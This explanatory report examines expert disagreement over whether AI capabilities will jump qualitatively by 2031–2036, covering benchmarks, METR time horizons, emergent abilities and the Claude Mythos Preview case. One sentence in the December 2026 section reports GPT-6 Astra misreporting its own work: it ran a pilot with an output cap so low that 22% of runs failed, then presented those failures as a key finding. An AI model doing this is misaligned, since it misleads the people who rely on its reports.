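# Will AI Capabilities Make a Qualitative Jump in the Next Five to Ten Years? Expert Disagreement and Uncertainty in the Forecasts

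## What is being forecast and who forecasts it

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video in response to instructions. Each system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models. Their abilities have grown quickly, and the people who follow them most closely disagree about how they will change over the next decade. Some expect steady improvement or a slowdown, while others expect a qualitative jump, meaning a sudden large gain in what AI can do.

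The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent rate. Or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research.

The five-to-ten-year window, counted from December 2026, ends between late 2031 and late 2036. A jump before late 2031 would also count, so a complete forecast needs both the probability of a jump by late 2031 and the probability of one by late 2036.

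### What drives progress

A new model starts out with no skills. Developers show it enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the data slightly better. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and Bengio and colleagues report that it still does. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that this will continue.

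Better algorithms are the second input. An improved training method reaches the same ability with less compute, and this gain multiplies the gain from using more compute. A developer who uses four times as much compute with a method that needs half as much has, in effect, eight times as much as before.

A growing share of AI improvement now comes after the initial training, much of it from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training shifts the model towards whatever earned a high grade. The method depends on how well attempts can be graded. Tasks are checkable when a computer can grade them quickly and at almost no cost, for example by running a program against a set of tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Choosing a research direction is a judgement task, because people find it hard to define success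 and may wait years to learn whether they achieved it.

The recent speed-up in AI progress reflects this difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the central question is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about this question.

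Two further inputs matter after training. A model can use more computation when answering, by writing out intermediate steps before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by placing it inside ordinary software that gives it tools and runs a loop in which the model issues a command, receives the result and uses it to select its next step. An agent can work on a task for hours instead of stopping after one answer, as a plain chatbot does.

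### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Benchmarks quickly become less useful, because once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, its scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, for example, tests models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months.

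High benchmark scores also tend to overstate a model's abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models rather than people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

To follow progress over longer periods, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's own overview. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

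expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this scale.

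A single score hides how uneven a model's abilities are across domains. The same model reached 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a step depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A bend in the ECI curve is therefore evidence of a change in ability, but weaker evidence than a bend in a temperature curve is of a change in temperature.

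The time horizon has more natural units, because it is measured in skilled-human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

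The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long GPT-5 can work alone, as people often assume. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. GPT-5's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

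The human comparison also needs careful interpretation, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The estimates are also rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used 228 tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12.

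### What AI could do in December 2026

The two strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Such models write and repair software, carry out long tasks as agents and sometimes solve problems that specialists had left open. Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). The models did worse at work that required judgement. In October Hong and colleagues tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, by the standards that its employees have to meet. The best two satisfied 65% of the criteria, but a manager would still have rejected their work or sent it back. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then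 treated those failures as a key finding about the models under test. In a second round in November, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again none of the six models met the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported METR's own tests of judgement, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. However, the range of work that models can do is growing. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

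People disagree about whether this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Loosely, AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Mowshowitz notes that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Other forecasters define the term so strictly that they put it decades away. People who give different dates for AGI may therefore be using different definitions.

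### Who makes the forecasts

No profession has clear authority on this question. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky pointed out that it draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on the whole. Organisations such as METR and Epoch AI now supply far better measurements than existed then, but turning measurements into a forecast is still a separate skill, and several kinds of people attempt it.

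Surveys most often ask AI researchers, who know the technology at first hand, including which methods have disappointed. Karnofsky doubted that this was enough. He compared relying on them alone to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. In his view, researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from predicting its course. He also saw signs that the respondents had not thought very hard, since a slightly different wording of the question produced much later dates.

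Superforecasters are generalists with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or two. They usually start from how often comparable things have happened and adjust from there. Few of them have worked on AI, and a good record over one year is only indirect evidence of skill over ten. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public in a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so their answers can be compared directly.

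Modellers break a forecast into parts and estimate each one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, represents the effect of AI on AI research as a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and that effort yields a more capable model. When METR published new evidence in November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised his view of each link separately. He became much more confident in the first link but only slightly more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. Treating the links separately lets critics see which one they dispute. The method's weakness is that the model leaves out anything its author failed to think of.

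Company leaders have information that outsiders lack, including access to unreleased models and their own staff's results, but they also have a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI. Outsiders can rarely check their claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

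Critics mostly base their arguments on the gap between test results and ordinary use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, and concluded that the projections overstate the length of tasks AI can reliably handle by a factor of dozens. This evidence is closer to what most people want to know, but it depends on what the companies choose to release.

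These groups overlap and talk to one another. Davidson and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year. Suppose someone, asked when AI will first run a research project from start to finish without help, answers as follows:

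| Date | Probability that it has happened by then |
|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 10% |
| Late 2031 | 25% |
| Late 2036 | 50% |
| Late 2055 | 75% |

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening by late 2031, 50% by late 2036 and 75% by late 2055. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The median is late 2036, the date with half the probability on each side. The quartiles, late 2031 and late 2055, mark off the first and last quarters of the probability. A newspaper might report that this person "predicts 2036", which would leave out the one-in-four chance that the event happens by late 2031 and the equal chance that it doesn't happen before late 2055. A second forecaster could have the same median but quartiles of 2034 and 2039, and would be much more certain that the date is close to 2036.

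Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 40 events a 25% chance, about ten should occur. If twenty occur, the probabilities were too low. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, so someone who gave a 25% chance to a jump by 2031 has not clearly made a mistake if it comes in 2030. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and hardly any outcomes are known yet for ten-year forecasts about modern generative AI.

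## What counts as a qualitative jump

Scoring a forecast of a qualitative jump requires a definition of one. The term covers three kinds of event. A level jump is a one-off gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, which need not involve a single large gain. A threshold crossing happens when smooth progress makes a new kind of task possible or worthwhile. One model can cause more than one of these, and people who disagree about whether a jump has happened often mean different kinds.

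### Level jumps, slope changes and threshold crossings

The natural unit for the size of a level jump is years of progress at the earlier rate, which AI Impacts also used in its historical study of discontinuities in technology. Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year and then gains 10 points in two months. The trend predicted 2.5 points for those two months, so the excess is 7.5 points. At 15 points a year, that is half a year of progress. In general:

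size of jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed

For the example, 10/15 − 2/12 = 0.5.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the index had been rising only 6 points a year, the same gain would have been a jump of one and a half years. Anyone who reports a jump therefore has to say which period they used to calculate the trend. The definition also doesn't specify how many years ahead of the trend a gain must be to count as "much larger" than predicted, so a forecast needs a cutoff. A jump of half a year stands out on a chart of one company's releases but would hardly matter over a decade, while a jump of three years would change almost anyone's plans.

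A change in slope can matter far more than a jump in level and be much harder to notice. If the same index speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year, its monthly gain rises from 1.25 points to 2.5, and each release may look unremarkable. After five years, though, the index is 75 points above the old trend, which would have needed another five years to reach that level.

A level jump and a slope change look identical at first, because each begins with a model above the old trend line. After a level jump, later models follow a higher line parallel to the old one, while after a slope change they rise further and further above it. If later models fall back to the old line, the first model was an outlier, or its developer had reached early the level the trend would have reached soon anyway.

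A threshold crossing does not require progress to accelerate. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt means doing the whole task by hand. With a success rate of p, using the AI takes 1 + 4(1 − p) hours on average. That is 4.2 hours at a 20% success rate, which is slower than doing the task by hand, and 3.8 hours at 30%, which is faster. A modest, predictable improvement has made a useless tool useful. Epoch AI's partly automated charts are a small real example. Solving open mathematical problems, which models began to do in 2026, is a much larger one.

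Even smooth progress crosses some threshold nearly every week, so a forecaster who counts every threshold will always find a jump. Defining a jump as the crossing of a threshold is useful only if the forecaster names an important task beforehand, such as running a research project from start to finish without help.

### Scores, attention and revenue

A leap in a test score is weak evidence of a leap in ability, because equal gains in ability produce very unequal gains in score. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows why. Solving its equation for ability gives:

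C − D = (1/s) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score, and the other symbols are as before. A gain in ability depends on the change in the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of a correct answer. Going from 2% to 4% raises this logarithm by 0.71, going from 10% to 20% raises it by 0.81, and going from 50% to 67% raises it by about 0.71. The three gains in ability are therefore nearly equal, although they add 2, 10 and 17 points to the score.

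Now suppose a model family improves in equal steps of 0.7. Its scores would run 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 58%, 73%, 85%, 92%. Someone watching only the score would see years of near-failure, then a dramatic rise, then a plateau, while ability grew at the same pace throughout. (The formula assumes that guessing earns nothing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, scores start near 25% and need a correction first.)

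Public attention is an even worse guide, because a company can attract millions of users by making an existing model free, without any improvement in the best AI.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is harder to fake. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would have sped up anyway as Anthropic's share increased. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold over three years, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

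### How forecasters can agree on the curve and disagree on the jump

An optimist and a sceptic could both expect the best ECI score to rise 14 points a year until 2036 and still disagree about whether there will be a qualitative jump. The sceptic expects none because the forecast contains no level jump or slope change. The optimist expects one because they think AI will start to run research projects alone at some point during that rise.

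The disagreement may be about words, in which case both, if asked, will give similar probabilities that AI runs such a project by 2031. Or they may disagree about how high a score that task requires, which more data on the slope won't settle.

Forecasters could also disagree about the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Another decade of 14-point annual gains would be a change in slope relative to the 2023 trend but a continuation of the 2026 trend. The recent rate is the better baseline for a forecast that starts in December 2026, because with the older one a forecaster could claim success for predicting a change that had already happened.

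### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about whether sudden gains are real or come from how people measure them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were "emergent", meaning that larger language models had them and smaller ones did not. On these tasks, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples including multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. The finding alarmed some people because it implied that a developer could test small models, find no sign of an ability, and then be surprised when a large model had it.

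Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these leaps. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time is correct in 0.1% of attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit, it is correct in 11% of attempts, at 90% in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. Accuracy per digit can therefore rise steadily while the score stays near zero and then climbs sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues graded the same kind of output on a smoother scale, the sudden gains largely disappeared.

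They did not always disappear, however, so harsh metrics can explain only some of the leaps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams to test models partway through training. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Both of these continuous measures still improved abruptly once the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain point.

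Part of the confusion comes from the word "emergent." *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some authors call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, which has nothing to do with suddenness. Wei's definition also depends on which models exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that if developers had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail measure but gradual on a finer one. In this report's terms, that is a threshold crossing. Someone who needs all ten digits of an answer gains almost nothing from a model that gets seven right, so the change is real for that user even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

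The most recent work is fairly encouraging about whether such a change can be predicted. Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so in *Hinted Scaling Laws* a Stanford team, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), made the tests easier by degrees. In one version they showed the model a worked solution with a share of the words blanked out. In another they showed only the first part of the solution, and in a third they let a stronger model influence each word of the answer.

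Small models then began to score. On a set of school mathematics problems, models without hints stayed at the noise floor until their training used about 10²² calculations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations scored more than 7%. More help also turned out to act much like more scale. The team could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to both, in which accuracy depends on the sum

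β₁ × scale + β₂ × hint level + β₃

and then set the hint level to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times more. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard extrapolation from the same models missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and tests in the study, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard extrapolation.

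This weakens the idea that scaling up must bring unforeseeable leaps. But the method needs an existing test with known solutions, and it compares models that differ only in scale. Nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict the effects of the changes developers made to their training methods in 2024.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using a procedure that penalizes curves that only fit past data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves for each measure, with t as the number of years since the first model in the data.

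| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A level jump, a slope change or both |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
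| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the last |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score on a finite date |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, meaning models trained to write out intermediate steps, in September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini.

Epoch AI compared the curves using cross-validation, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. They then repeated the process, adding one data point each time. They had decided in advance to use six months as the main test, because a longer horizon would have left too little data. They also checked whether the best-performing curve changed when they prepared the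 data in four different ways and when they dropped observations in turn.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The curve that fit best across the three treated reasoning models separately from other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance followed by a trend two to three times as fast, so 2024 is best described as both a jump in level and a change in slope.

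On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's own author, reaches a similar result by estimating how long the tasks would take a typical AI researcher. It finds that one curve, doubling about every five months, fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 well.

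The evidence for acceleration also has some weaknesses. The three measures that show it all rest mainly on programming and mathematics, so they provide less independent evidence than three separate measures would. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that a line with a break still fit METR's data better than a straight line in repeated tests that each left out a random fifth of the data, but warned that METR's method might itself produce the break. The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also relies on a distinction that nobody knew about until after the event.

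For a ten-year forecast, the largest gap is whether progress will stay steady at the new pace, as the reasoning split implies, or keep speeding up, as a quadratic or exponential curve implies. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The data can barely separate the two possibilities six months ahead, but their forecasts for 2036 would be very different.

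### The reasoning models of 2024

By a rough calculation, o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the older trend when it was released in mid-September 2024. The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, at 130. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the trend would have reached about 131.4 by mid-September. According to Epoch AI, o1-mini scored 136.6, which is 5.2 points higher. The 90% interval on its score gives a range of roughly three to thirteen months, and the estimate is also fragile because it starts from a single model. This was probably a level jump if the cutoff is six months of progress, but not if it is two years.

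The slope change is easier to defend because progress continued at more than twice the old rate long enough for Epoch AI to find the change again in 2026. Its timing and size are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October. During those months, developers were giving models more computation for each answer, using reinforcement learning more heavily, and training models to write out their reasoning. The trend data cannot separate the effects of these three changes, so saying that reasoning models caused the jump is an oversimplification.

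An apparent jump on WeirdML had mostly disappeared seven months later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 1.9 hours on the benchmark in June 2024. With a doubling every five months, the figure for September should have been about 2.8 hours, but *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 6.2 hours for o1-preview, which would have looked like nearly six months of progress arriving at once. By April 2025, the same trend predicted about 7.5 hours and o4-mini had 8.4, so the trend had almost caught up. The error ranges are wide enough that o1-preview's lead may have been partly noise. Even so, anyone who had announced a lasting jump in September 2024 on this evidence would have been wrong about WeirdML, though right about the ECI.

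### Claude Mythos Preview

The second case is harder to judge because it is more recent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, citing the model's skill at attacking software. Anthropic measured it on its own version of the ECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company's earlier models had followed a steady trend for years, and Mythos Preview scored above that trend.

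*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the result, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. The earlier trend was 15.7 points a year. The formula gives 8/15.7 − 2/12, or about 0.34 years, so the level jump was roughly four months. Todd's description of about six months of progress in two implies a jump of the same size. The measurement error is nearly as large as the jump. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and an error of four points in its score would change the estimated jump by three months.

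Anthropic also compared the slopes before and after a chosen break, and found that the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the break fell. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the later rate to 67.4. That one change more than doubles the rate, so the result depends almost entirely on the last data point. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

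Later results were mixed. By July, Anthropic had placed Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on the old line and two newer models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, above it. It saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 above the old line too, roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. Anthropic recalculates the whole scale for each report, so scores from different reports aren't directly comparable, and the fact that they stayed between 161 and 162 doesn't mean progress stopped. Because several later models also scored above the old line, a pure fluke is less likely, but it's not yet clear whether the gap is constant, as after a level jump, or widening, as after a slope change.

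The choice of comparison matters just as much. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that when Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but was not an acceleration once other companies' models were included. If the forecast concerns the best AI that anyone has built, then on this evidence general ability did not jump, and Anthropic caught up after being behind. The conversion is approximate, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suspects errors in it. Todd suggests that the results may also differ because Anthropic's index probably gives more weight to coding and agentic work.

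A time-horizon measurement might have helped, but METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's score is for the stronger version it launched in April. A large enough jump can also exceed what existing tests can measure. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimated a time horizon of 40 hours for the launch version, beyond what METR's tasks could then measure.

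How long the gain should last depends on its cause. Todd listed four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks that will keep producing gains, and AI that was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two most plausible. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also credited the model's extra size, since Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend line. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it withheld the details. Extra size gives a one-off gain unless the company keeps enlarging its models faster than before. A research speed-up would produce a slope change, and METR examined the evidence for such a speed-up at Anthropic later in the year.

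The best evidence for a threshold crossing comes from computer security. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a more formal version of the test, without some of the browser's defences, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview produced working attacks very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the earlier models when the testers removed those flaws. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

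Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made an independent estimate by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test the ability to exploit known flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Mythos Preview therefore made a moderate jump in level in this domain and also crossed a threshold. If progress had stayed on trend, AI would have reached the same level around November 2026. For a forecast that runs to 2036, those seven months matter less than automated attacks becoming practical.

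The evidence of a jump is much weaker for finding unknown flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting known ones. At 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had supplied up to $100 million in free usage, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

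## Arguments from trends and from past technologies

The most common argument for a jump takes a measure of AI ability that has been rising steadily and extends the trend a few years to predict what AI will be able to do. This assumes that the measure is sound, that the trend will last, and that performance on test tasks tracks performance in real work. Sceptics such as Naam mostly dispute the third assumption. But if either of the first two is false, the forecast fails even for test tasks.

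An unbroken trend has no jump in level or change in slope, so it can support at most a forecast that AI will cross a threshold, such as completing tasks that take as long as a research project.

Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

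### How METR builds the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that a computer can score. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

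METR timed more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks nobody had a usable time, so researchers estimated it. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

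Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent would then succeed 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and 23% of the time on one four times as long. Doubling that horizon might therefore raise the chance of success on a given task from 36% to 50%, a useful but hardly dramatic gain.

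High reliability is much further off. If the curve kept that shape, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and eight minutes at 99%. The eight-minute figure is a rough calculation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

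The human times are the weakest part of the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis treating those times as uncertain. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

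The doubling time is more robust because METR fits the trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up without tilting it. An error of this kind changes the date at which AI reaches some task length by

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date by about four months, and a tenfold error shifts it by a year. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on some of METR's own software problems, they found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did, and that the AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A forecast based on experienced staff's times would therefore be about 8 to 15 months later.

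An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would then be even shorter than METR's estimate.

Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found a different distortion. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

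This probably explains part of the apparent acceleration. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, so the best models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the leading models have stayed above 30 minutes.

### How the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

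Kwa and colleagues originally estimated, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. They already suspected that the trend had recently sped up, because o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain.

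In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress did speed up, but no model made a very large jump over the one before it.

METR's January 2026 revision showed how much its estimates depend on the tasks used. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Although the models hadn't changed, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

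On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

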